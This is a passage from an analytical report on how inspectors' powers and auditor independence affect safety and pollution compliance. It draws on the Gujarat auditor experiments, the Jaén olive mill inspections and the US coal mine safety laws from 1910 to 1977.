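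Schubert and colleagues also wanted to assess inspections by accident insurers, which inspect workplaces in Germany alongside the state. The insurers supplied no reports, citing data protection. In 2023 they carried out 502,859 inspections and the state inspectorates 133,564, so the review has no data on almost four-fifths of German inspections. This gap is unfortunate because insurers pay for injuries and so have a financial reason to prevent them, which few other private inspectors have.

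### Penalties, orders and advice

Several reviews have tried to separate the effect of penalties from the effect of the inspection itself. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, selected 43 studies from almost 12,000 records and graded the evidence on nine groups of policies. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. Two summaries of the review from Tompa's own institute, the Institute for Work & Health, differ on how strong the evidence is that inspections without penalties do not reduce injuries. The press release *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries* calls it "strong", while an earlier article called it "moderate".

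The correct rating for the evidence on penalty-free inspections is almost certainly "moderate." The review's abstract reports strong evidence for only three of the nine groups. *Policy Can Improve Occupational Health and Safety* (2016), a summary from a co-author's agency, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, lists the three strong findings: penalties reduce injuries, consultation generally does not, and smoke-free workplace laws work. It lists the finding on penalty-free inspections as moderate.

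The comparison can also mislead because inspectors penalise workplaces where they find violations, so the penalty-free group includes many workplaces where they found little to fix. Injuries there might not fall much even if penalties had no effect. The opposite error is also possible, because a workplace inspected after an unusually bad year will probably have fewer injuries the next year whatever the inspector does. The olive mill study avoids both problems because the researchers assigned the mills to technicians or advisers before anyone knew how the operators would respond.

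Among businesses at fixed sites, such as factories and farms, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries (2025) found that the rate of injury compensation claims fell by 24.7% after an inspection with a citation, by 15.5% after one without, and by 1.2% at businesses that were not inspected. The fall without a citation was more than half as large as the fall with one, which does not fit a simple rule that inspections need penalties. Inspections without a citation still carried a threat, however, because the employer knew that the inspector could have issued one and might return.

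Consultation had some success in Washington too. *Inspections, consultations continue to drive down workers' comp rates in Washington state*, a report in the trade magazine Safety+Health, gives a 30% fall in claims at fixed sites after consultation and a 3.1% fall at those without any visit. However, employers request these consultations, and those who do may already be planning improvements. Consultation also carries some obligation, since employers must correct any violations the consultant finds, though they receive no citation (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2018). Few businesses have only a consultation in a given year, and some of the department's yearly results for this group are not statistically significant (2025).

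Larger sanctions seem to work better. In the studies that Schubert and colleagues reviewed, high penalties made enforcement more effective but low ones did not, which is consistent with the cost comparison in the previous section. Inspections that ended in orders also led to more safety measures than inspections without orders. But operators may respond only where they expect to be caught. In one American study, companies that had broken the rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states.

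The content of an inspector's order may matter as much as the power to enforce it. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* and found that enforcement had fairly consistent but small effects. Engineering changes reduced injuries more, particularly when they did not depend on workers choosing to use them. An order to install a machine guard is therefore likely to prevent more injuries than an order to remind workers to be careful, even if both carry the same fine.

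### From fines to stop orders

Almost none of this evidence concerns stop orders. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013) found no studies of workplace closures, prosecutions or warnings good enough to include, and judged the effect of fines uncertain. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment* (Bondebjerg and colleagues, 2023) mapped 21 studies of inspection activity but only five of sanctions of any kind. The category of "penalties" can also be misleading. *Inspections with penalties help reduce workplace injuries* (Cottrill, 2016) reports that the Tompa review counted orders as penalties and found them effective even without a fine. That supports giving inspectors power to require repairs, but an order to repair something by a deadline usually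 lets work continue.

A stop order has the greatest advantage over a repair deadline when a hazard is acute. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance each day of causing a fatal accident, and the operator takes the full six months that the olive mills had to correct it. The chance of an accident before the repair is 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 84%. A stop order that removes everyone avoids that danger even if the repair takes just as long. If the daily chance is one in 100,000, six months of continued work adds a risk of only about 0.2%, and a deadline will usually be enough. A study of injury rates in the years after an inspection mostly measures the benefit of repairs and deterrence, and would largely miss an accident that a stop order prevented on the day of the visit.

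Stop orders are also harder for inspectors to use because they disrupt operators more. Olive mills operate only during a seasonal campaign, so closing one for a week would have hurt its owner far more than requiring better wiring. The technicians in Jaén used a power mild enough to apply at every mill, and their success does not show how often they would have been willing to close one. The study also does not show how much a stop order would add for an agency that can already require repairs and impose fines. At most, it suggests that operators respond to a demand they cannot lawfully refuse. A stop order is such a demand, but its effect depends on whether inspectors issue it.

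### From injuries to catastrophes

The injury studies also leave out most of the risk of major accidents that makes an industry high-hazard. Workplaces entered OSHA's lottery based on their injury rates, and the main outcome measured was injuries that kept someone off work. A nursing home with many back injuries could easily qualify, while a chemical plant with few injuries might never enter, even if it had a large tank of explosive gas. The resulting average gives a sprained back the same weight as a serious burn.

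Suppose a plant has 20 serious injuries a year from falls, lifting and machinery, and a one in 1,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 50 people. Inspectors who reduce the injuries by 10% prevent two a year, and a large study of such plants would detect the improvement. But if they never examine the pressure vessels, an explosion is as likely as before. The study would still count the inspections as a success if the manager paid for new handrails by postponing valve tests, which might double the chance of an explosion.

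Injuries and catastrophes can share causes. A manager who neglects guardrails may also neglect valves, and an inspector who can compel repairs may improve both. The results from the olive mills support this a little. Mills corrected 85% of faults in fire prevention and protection when technicians required it, and 19% when advisers recommended it. The gap was at least as wide as for machinery or premises, so binding power was useful against more than trivial hazards. However, an explosion at a small mill is a much smaller disaster than one at a refinery, and the mills' inspectors worked through a list of familiar risks. The causes of a catastrophe may be more like the problems in Norwegian home care. For example, an inspector may not see a decision to postpone maintenance or a confused division of responsibility during a visit.

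Binding power may also be more useful against catastrophes than the injury studies suggest. A company worth $200 million loses everything whether it causes $200 million or $2 billion of damage, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the larger accident. Fines after the accident cannot correct this, because the company would have no money left to pay them. An inspector's power to require precautions beforehand, or to halt work until they are in place, does not depend on the company's ability to pay. Testing this argument requires an industry with enough disasters to count and inspectors whose powers changed over time, and American coal mining is the best candidate.

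## Experiments on who chooses and pays the inspector

The olive mill study varied inspectors' powers but not who employed them. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat instead changed who chose and paid the auditors, who had no power over the industrial plants they visited. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this change removed about 80% of false reports that plants met pollution limits, and that the dirtiest plants then polluted less.

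### How payment biases findings

In most private auditing, the operator can look for an auditor known to be lenient and replace a strict one the following year. An operator that sees a draft of the report can also dispute each finding before a regulator or customer reads it. An auditor under this pressure may approve something dangerous, as happened at Brazil's Brumadinho dam, which outside auditors certified as stable months before it collapsed in 2019. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) describes the same conflict of interest among auditors of carbon-offset projects.

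An auditor can be biased without being corrupt. Some psychologists argue that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. Price competition adds to the problem. If the auditor and the client both know in advance what the report will conclude, measurements waste money, and an auditor who skips them can charge the least.

Defenders of client-paid auditing reply that auditors sell credibility. A certificate is worth buying only if regulators, insurers or customers believe it, so an auditor with a record of false reports should lose business. For this to work, false reports must come to light, and readers must remember who wrote them. Enough clients must also want an honest report. Suppose that a fraction *s* of an auditor's clients break the rules and would leave after an honest report. Suppose also that writing false reports for them carries a yearly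 chance *p* of exposure, which would cost the auditor every client. If all clients pay the same fee, an honest auditor keeps 1 − *s* of its income and a dishonest one keeps 1 − *p* on average. Honesty therefore pays only if

*p* > *s*

If one client in 20 breaks the rules, a chance of exposure just above 5% is enough to keep an inspector honest, but if 40% of clients do, the chance must exceed 40%. Raising the fee does not help, because it makes honest and dishonest work more profitable in the same proportion. The argument that reputation keeps inspectors honest is therefore weakest in industries where violations are common.

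### The Gujarat auditors

Pollution violations were common in Gujarat. In the mid-1990s the Gujarat Pollution Control Board had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 plants, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016). In 1996 the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who would visit three times a year, take samples and report to both the plant and the board. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, and many auditors were evidently not taking all the required samples.

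Duflo and colleagues studied all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly placed 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

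At the end, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), but the re-checks found 59% of readings above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checked readings. The auditors also failed to identify some very clean plants, probably because writing down a safe number cost less than measuring. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

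The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some misreporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations where the new rules applied, so an influx of more honest auditors cannot explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, though this was only marginally significant, and air pollution hardly changed. Part of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrank it to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were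 genuine, because those plants had a history of violations. Most of the reduction came at very dirty plants, and the proportion of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

This pattern matches the board's use of its powers. The board could close plants or have their water and electricity cut off, and it had disconnected about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Readings more than ten times the limit led to a closure notice or disconnection more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings below 1.5 times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from truthful reports. If the board could only have published the reports, the plants might have ignored them.

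The reformed audits seem to have been worth the money. The researchers tentatively estimated that they cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, relying mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### What reputation achieved in the same market

*What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, examined whether accurate auditors could prosper under the old rules. The researchers could measure the accuracy of 17 of the 45 audit firms. Fifteen of the 17 reported less pollution than the re-checks found, though the gap was statistically significant for only seven. The worst firm underreported by 1.5 standard deviations, while a few were about right.

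The accurate firms survived and seem to have earned more. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, but there were so few firms that this difference could be due to chance. Its clients also had 22% fewer costly penalties, even though the board had recorded similar pollution at other plants. The researchers' best explanation is that relatively clean plants hired reputable auditors to show the board that they would comply. The head of the board said the board knew which auditors were good.

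Reputation therefore had some value, but only enough to support a niche for honest auditors. Dirty plants had no use for a reputable auditor and could easily hire a less reputable one. Many auditors also sold consulting to plants, often for more than an audit fee, which gave them another reason to please clients. Markets with a few large auditors may do better because each has more to lose, but Duflo and colleagues point out that the few large American accounting and credit-rating firms still produced unreliable reports.

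### Which parts of the package worked

The sample was too small to test random assignment, pooled fees and re-checks separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the effect. The inequality above suggests that each depended on the others. Under random assignment, a plant cannot punish an honest auditor by leaving, so *s* falls to zero, but if nobody re-checks the readings, *p* is also zero and a lazy auditor can still invent them. With re-checks but no random assignment, auditors still compete for clients who want lenient audits. The fee must also cover the cost of sampling.

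The effect of accuracy pay is easier to isolate because it began a year later. Auditors' reported readings jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, relative to existing trends. This comparison was not randomised, since accuracy pay began at all the plants under the new rules at once, but the timing is persuasive. The evidence for re-checks is weaker. At plants under the old rules, auditors became more accurate just after another of their clients was re-checked, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

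Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. An auditor who switched from inventing readings to measuring them spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit and received only about 21,000 more. Honest work made the average audit less profitable, unless the auditor counted the risk of losing future work by inventing readings.

### More visits by the regulator

The same team ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the board's own inspections. Recently retired board staff raised inspections at a random group of plants from about two to four a year, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. These plants were more than twice as likely to receive a citation. However, Duflo and colleagues reported in an early version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the board found no additional extreme polluters and that average pollution did not measurably fall.

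In the published article, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues blame poor targeting. They had required the board to allocate the extra inspections at random. Normally the board chose which plants to visit. It inspected half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the data, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the board led to three times as much clean-up as the same number of random ones.

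Assigning auditors at random helped, but choosing which plants to inspect at random wasted effort. Every plant in the audit scheme needed an audit anyway, so random assignment only stopped plants from choosing their auditors. In the other experiment, random selection sent inspectors to plants where they had little to find. The board already had the power to close plants, but it had poor information about which ones deserved it, and doubling the visits added little information.

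### Town halls and factories

Italy's reform of municipal auditing comes closer to isolating the effect of how auditors are assigned. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who reviewed their budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that switched early with those that switched later.

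The share of auditors who served a second term fell from 57% to 1%, and the share who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. Towns then increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax. Vannutelli found larger effects where mayors had probably had more influence over auditors and where the auditors had more expertise. Assigning an auditor who does not understand the operation could therefore reduce the benefit. Despite these gains, large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee in 2019.

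Private auditors also inspect factories for the brands that buy from them. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers in a Pakistani factory with locked exits and barred windows, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They counted violations of child labour, pay, safety and other rules, and compared audits of the same factory over time.

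Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. All-female teams reported about 5% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more. Seven additional training courses for a team's best-trained member were associated with about one more reported violation, compared with an average of 6.5. The count also rose with experience, though by less with each additional year, while graduate degrees made no detectable difference. Nobody re-checked the factories, so a higher count suggests a more thorough audit but does not prove it.

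The 8% effect of payment is much smaller than the effect of the package in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so even a factory that paid could not easily choose a lenient auditor. Although the two studies measured different things, together they suggest that control over the choice of auditor distorts audits more than who pays.

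### Remedies and the evidence for them

India has since adopted part of the Gujarat package nationally. Its 2025 rules require environmental auditors to be assigned randomly and bar them from auditing businesses with which they have other ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address conflicts of interest from payment and leave fees to later guidelines. A milder alternative is to cap the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites this benchmark in proposing safeguards for auditors of AI companies.

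Re-checks need not come from the government. American accounting firms reviewed one another's work until a 2002 law gave the task of inspecting audits of listed companies to an independent board. *Audit the Auditors* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a trade-off in which fellow auditors bring more professional judgment, but the board can commit itself to a level of checking before auditors decide how hard to work. Gujarat's auditors likewise knew in advance that one reading in five would face a re-check. A second team can easily repeat a pollution reading, but an opinion that a dam will stand or that a reactor is safe is much harder to re-check, because it may be wrong for years before anything happens.

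Liability could deter auditors more than decertification does, because damages can exceed the income a decertified auditor loses. If exposure also cost an auditor three years' income in damages, honest reporting would be more profitable when 4*p* > *s*. With 40% of clients breaking the rules, the chance of exposure needed would fall from 40% to 10%. However, a small audit firm may be unable to pay such damages.

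| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Auditors cannot build a long relationship with one operator | Weak to moderate. Returning factory auditors reported 4% fewer violations, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports. |
| Assignment by a third party | The operator cannot choose a lenient auditor or replace a strict one | Strongest. It was part of the successful Gujarat package, and Italian towns' finances improved when mayors lost the choice. |
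| Pooled fees | The auditor's pay does not come directly from the operator | Moderate as part of a package. Nobody has isolated the effect in Gujarat, and factory auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid. |
| Re-checks | False reports are more likely to come to light | Good as part of a package, with tentative signs of a separate effect in Gujarat. They require findings that someone else can verify. |
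| Accuracy pay | Careful work earns more | Promising. Gujarat auditors' reported readings rose sharply when it began, but the comparison was not randomised. |
| Auditor liability | A false report can cost more than the auditor's business | Untested in these studies. The threat of decertification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest under the old rules. |

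## American coal mines, where inspectors gained powers one law at a time

Coal mining killed more than 2,000 Americans in most years from 1905 to 1930, enough for researchers to track changes in the risk. Congress gave federal mine inspectors their powers in stages, including a right to enter mines in 1941, stop orders in 1952, and fines for breaking safety rules in 1969. Each law was a natural experiment, a change that researchers could study but did not control, so death rates before and after each one may show which powers saved lives.

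### Eight changes between 1910 and 1977

MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* describes the steps in this table. Each death rate is an average over the five years before or after the year of a change, calculated from the yearly totals in MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*.

| Year | Change | Deaths per 1,000 miners a year, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | A new Bureau of Mines could research accidents but had no right to inspect | 3.84 | 3.40 |
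| 1941 | Federal inspectors could enter coal mines, but there were no federal standards | 2.27 | 2.64 |
| 1947 | First federal standards, with no means of enforcement, expiring after a year | 2.64 | 1.47 |
| 1952 | Imminent danger withdrawal orders and yearly inspections, with small mines exempt | 1.73 | 1.56 |
| 1966 | Small underground mines covered, and withdrawal orders for repeated unwarrantable failures | 1.74 | 1.70 |
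| 1969 | Four inspections a year underground, stricter standards, fines for all violations and criminal penalties for wilful ones | 1.76 | 1.10 |
| 1973 | Enforcement separated from the Bureau of Mines, which was also responsible for developing mineral resources | 1.55 | 0.60 |
| 1977 | Enforcement moved to the Labor Department under MSHA, with an independent review commission and compulsory training | 0.76 | 0.52 |

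For three decades after 1910, the Bureau of Mines relied on persuasion. According to Coal Age, a trade magazine, the bureau's engineers inspected mines only now and then, and only where managers agreed. States had their own mining laws, but Fishback, who studied them, found that large coal companies kept these laws narrow and weakened their enforcement. In 1940, 91 miners died at Bartley, West Virginia, and 73 at Neffs, Ohio. Congress then passed an inspection bill that had been pending for two years, as the Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions* recounts. Managers now risked a $500 fine and 60 days in jail if they refused an inspector entry, but they could lawfully ignore all of the inspector's recommendations.

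The 1947 standards followed an explosion at Centralia, Illinois. Inspectors could report violations to the operator and the state, but could not punish them.

Inspectors gained the power to stop work after another Illinois explosion, which killed 119 miners at West Frankfort in December 1951. Henderson's doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining* (1976), describes the resulting law. An inspector who found an imminent danger of an explosion, a fire, a flood, or an accident to the vehicles and hoists that carried miners had to order the miners out. For any other violation, including a badly supported roof, the inspector set a deadline and work could continue. If the operator missed the deadline, a withdrawal order could follow. Operators faced a fine of up to $2,000 for disobeying a withdrawal order, but no fine for breaking a safety standard. The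 law exempted mines with fewer than 15 underground workers. It required spark-proof electrical equipment only in mines classed as gassy, and even these could keep using their existing equipment until it wore out.

The 1966 law ended the exemption for small mines. The 1969 law, passed after an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, raised the minimum airflow in soft-coal mines from 6,000 to 9,000 cubic feet a minute. It also required methane tests every 20 minutes where electrical equipment was running, set limits on coal dust, and made operators pay miners idled by a withdrawal order for at least the rest of the shift. The number of inspectors grew from 327 in 1970 to 1,521 in 1972, about half of them health specialists.

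### Separating a law from a trend

Comparing averages before and after each law can easily mislead. The largest percentage fall in the table before 1973 came around the 1947 law, which lasted a year and which nobody could enforce. The rate rose after 1941, but it is measured per miner rather than per hour worked, and miners probably worked longer hours during the war than during the Depression. Congress also tended to act after disasters, so the years before a law often look unusually deadly.

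Researchers try to deal with underlying trends by using an interrupted time series. They fit a line to the death rate before a law and test whether the rate then departs from it. A simple version is

*Y*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D*ₜ + *d* × *D*ₜ × (*t* − *T*) + *e*ₜ

Here *Y*ₜ is the death rate in year *t*, *T* is the year of the law, and *D*ₜ is 0 before the law and 1 from then on. The existing trend is *b*, the immediate jump is *c*, the change in the trend is *d*, and *e*ₜ is everything else that affects that year's rate. Suppose the rate has been falling by 0.05 a year, is 2.0 when a new law takes effect, and is 1.5 ten years later. Comparing average rates before and after the law would suggest that it helped, but the model would attribute none of the decline to the law, because the old trend already led to 1.5.

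The method has two common weaknesses. First, conditions in one year tend to persist into the next, so the errors are related. The University of Delaware's *Time Series Analysis* explains that ordinary formulas then make chance movements look significant too often. Second, the result can depend on the choice of baseline. Deaths averaged 1.73 per 1,000 miners from 1947 to 1951 and 1.56 from 1953 to 1957, an apparent 10% improvement after the 1952 law. If the baseline starts in 1949 instead, its average falls to 1.43, and the death rate appears to rise 9% after the law.

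### The puzzle of 1941 and 1952

Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, used an interrupted time series analysis to study the laws of 1941, 1952 and 1969. They found that the 1941 and 1969 laws significantly reduced the death rate, but the 1952 law did not. This counts against the view that inspectors are effective only if they can stop work, because the 1941 law gave inspectors only the power to enter mines, while the 1952 law also let them order miners out.

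Access alone may have helped, because inspectors who entered mines for the first time could point out hazards that managers had missed, and miners and state officials could use the findings to press for changes. Lewis-Beck and Alford thought a law's place in the sequence affected its success, and the first inspectors may well have found the hazards that were cheapest to fix. But the timing is evidence against a quick effect. Adams (1944), in *Coal-Mine Accidents In The United States, 1941*, reported that the fatal accident rate in 1941 was already lower than in any year since 1930 except 1933. The law passed only that May, so inspectors can have contributed little to the improvement. Deaths per 1,000 miners then rose to 2.98 in 1943 and did not fall below 2 until 1948.

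The federal government seized the unionised mines and ran them from June 1946 to March 1947, enforcing a Federal Mine Safety Code there. Henderson notes that the code stayed in the union's contract with operators after the government returned the mines. Many operators therefore had a contractual duty to follow safety rules for about half the period between the 1941 and 1952 laws. A time series that includes the laws of 1941, 1952 and 1969 but not the code would probably attribute the code's benefits to the 1941 law. The end of the war could also have lowered the death rate. The 1941 result is therefore weak evidence that giving inspectors access alone saves lives.

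Mechanisation is a less convincing explanation. New machines let fewer miners produce more coal, and roof bolts, which pin layers of rock together, made their work safer. By 1961 miners dug more than 60% of output under bolted roofs, according to Coal Age's *Safety Gains Marred by Massive Fire and Explosion in 1968*. But in the soft-coal mines Henderson studied, deaths per ton fell by about 5% a year from 1940 to 1969, while deaths per hour hardly declined. Mechanisation mostly reduced the hours miners spent underground for each ton.

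The law's narrow scope best explains the 1952 result. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Coal Mine Safety Act of 1952*, the House committee behind the law targeted the roughly 10% of mining deaths caused by disasters, which it defined as accidents killing at least five people. James Hyslop, a coal company president who supported the law, blamed most of the other 90% on individual miners. Preventing every disaster would have reduced deaths by only about a tenth, and a few large explosions can change the yearly rate by more than that. Roof falls were historically the most common cause of death for coal miners, but an inspector who thought a roof was about to fall could not use the law's imminent danger power to clear the area.

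### Henderson's tests of the 1952 law

Henderson looked for smaller effects by comparing deaths that the law targeted with other deaths. In underground soft-coal mines, explosions and electricity caused 0.186 deaths for each death from other causes before the law, and 0.161 afterwards. He judged the difference far too small to be significant and concluded that the law had prevented no injuries.

His test was unlikely to detect a benefit of realistic size. For the fall in the ratio to be significant, it had to reach 0.107, which meant the law had to prevent more than half of the deaths it targeted. His other main test, which compared death rates in large and very small mines, needed a relative change of about a third. Neither test would have detected a one-quarter reduction in explosion and electrical deaths. The evidence shows no detectable effect, but it does not support his statement that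 the direct benefits "were zero".

The law may also have moved some work to more dangerous mines. The exempt small mines grew from 63% to 82% of all underground mines, and from 4.6% to 8.5% of soft-coal output. Between 1950 and 1965, mines with fewer than ten workers averaged about 3.5 times as many deaths per ton as those with 20 or more. If all the exempt mines were that dangerous, the shift would have raised underground deaths per ton by about 13%, enough to cancel the benefit of preventing every disaster.

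It is less clear that the law caused the shift. If it had, many more mines should have appeared just below the threshold, since an operator with 17 workers could have escaped regulation by dismissing three. Instead, the share of mines with 10 to 14 workers fell slightly, and the growth was among mines with one to four. Henderson admitted that he had no good explanation for this in soft-coal mining. Small mines may have been multiplying for other reasons, in which case the law failed only in not covering them.

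### Extending the law to small mines

The 1966 law offers a better comparison, because its main change affected small mines and left large ones almost as they were. Henderson used figures from 1950 to 1965 to build an equation that predicted deaths in mines with fewer than ten workers from their output and the death rate in larger mines. It predicted 40, 48 and 36 deaths for 1967, 1968 and 1969. The actual numbers were 21, 25 and 16, about 20 fewer a year on average.

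No single year's difference was significant at the usual 95% level, and the equation explained only a quarter of the earlier variation. The figure for 1968 is also too high because the Farmington explosion raised the death rate in large mines, which pushed up the prediction for small ones. But 1967 and 1969 show nearly the same shortfall. The hourly death rate in small mines also fell from an average of 2.5 times the rate in larger mines to 1.5 times.

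Some of this improvement may have come from closures. The number of underground soft-coal mines fell from 6,229 in 1965 to 3,450 in 1969, and the mines that survived were probably safer than those that closed. Henderson also cites an earlier analysis by Witt, Palomba and Palomba, which found that deaths per hour rose significantly after the 1966 law. But that analysis covered the whole underground industry, where a change limited to small mines was easy to miss. Henderson's narrower comparison suits the question better, and it suggests that extending enforcement to small mines saved lives, whether by making them safer or by driving the most dangerous out of business.

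### The dispute over 1969

Studies disagree most about the 1969 law, which was the broadest. Lewis-Beck and Alford found that it significantly reduced the death rate. Henderson extended the 1940 to 1969 trends in underground soft-coal mines, compared them with what happened, and found no effect on deaths. Much of the difference comes from whether deaths are counted per hour worked or per ton of coal.

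| Year | Deaths per million hours, predicted | Actual | Deaths per million tons, predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 1971 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 1972 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 1973 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

By 1973 the hourly rate was less than half the predicted rate, a significant difference. The rate per ton was 19% below its prediction, but within the confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.57.

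Henderson preferred the rate per ton because the law made miners spend time on compliance. If two hours of an eight-hour shift are spent on paperwork and tests that never injure anyone, deaths per hour fall by a quarter even though digging coal is as dangerous as before. He thought an effect like this explained the whole fall in the hourly rate.

His own figures make that hard to believe. Dividing deaths per ton by deaths per hour gives the hours worked per ton, which rose from 0.54 in 1970 to 0.71 in 1973. If every extra hour had been free of risk, the hourly death rate would have fallen by about 25%, but it fell by 60%. Deaths per ton fell by 46% in those three years, while the old trend would have reduced them by about 15%. That comparison somewhat overstates the law's effect because 1970 was a bad year.

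Henderson could reply that productivity would have kept rising without the law, so the true number of extra hours was larger. On his trend lines, compliance time could account for most of the gap in the hourly rate. But this assumes the law caused the entire loss of productivity. Neumann and Nelson (1982) blamed it for only about a third of the fall between 1970 and 1976, according to *Worker Safety and the Coal Market* (1983), a summary of their study in the magazine *Regulation*. Henderson's argument also treats slower work only as a burden of compliance, though a slower pace may itself protect miners. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), found that output per worker and accident rates both fell in mines near a recent disaster.

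The rate per ton measures how many miners die producing a given amount of coal. The rate per hour matters more to a miner deciding whether to take the job, and by that measure the 1970s were much safer. *Fatality rates and regulatory policies in bituminous coal mining, United States, 1959-1981* (Weeks and Fox, 1983) found that death rates had changed little in underground mines and were rising in surface mines during the 11 years before the law. Both fell afterwards, so a shift from underground to surface mining cannot explain the improvement. The rate across all coal mines was already at a record low in 1969, at 0.85 deaths per million hours, according to *Injury Experience in Coal Mining, 1969* (Moyer, 1973). MSHA figures imply about 0.29 in 1980, almost two-thirds lower.

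The law probably caused only part of the fall in deaths. Neumann and Nelson used data from 1950 to 1976 and allowed for wages, accident costs and technology. They estimated that the law directly prevented 16 deaths in 1976 and that the closure of small mines prevented another four. Since 141 coal miners died that year, this implies a reduction of about 12%, far less than the overall fall. They called their estimate imprecise, so the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller.

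Neumann and Nelson also found that reported accidents rose by about 25% after the law. Better reporting explains some of this, and officials had changed the definition of a reportable injury in 1972. The increase was smaller but still significant when accidents that kept a miner off work for three days or less were left out. Neumann and Nelson suggested that the law may have replaced some deaths with injuries.

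### Inspectors, fines and stop orders

The 1969 law changed standards, penalties and inspections together, so a national time series cannot show which mattered most. Comparisons between mines can help. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that inspectors lowered the rates of deaths and injuries, while fines had a negligible effect. It also found that faster production led to more injuries.

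Fines had little effect because they could be small and operators could negotiate them down. The maximum was $10,000 and there was no minimum, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969*. The government assessed $44.4 million in fines from 1970 to May 1974 but settled for about $7 million, according to a union report that Henderson cites. An operator could therefore expect to pay about 16 cents for each dollar assessed.

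Boden (1985), in *Government regulation of occupational safety*, studied 535 underground mines from 1973 to 1975. He estimated that 25% more inspections would have reduced fatal accidents by 13% and disabling ones by 18%. For a mine that received only the legal minimum of four inspections a year, that would have meant one more. The estimate may not hold for a large increase, since inspectors would probably find less on later visits.

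These results do not isolate the effect of stop orders, because every inspector in Boden's data could order miners out. Each visit therefore combined advice, a search for hazards and the threat of a halt. If fines did little, it may have been the threat of lost production that operators took seriously, as the cost comparison in an earlier section would suggest. Alternatively, managers may have fixed hazards simply because inspectors pointed them out. The olive mill study makes that less likely, because mills corrected far fewer hazards when inspectors could only recommend fixes.

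### From the 1973 separation to the present agency

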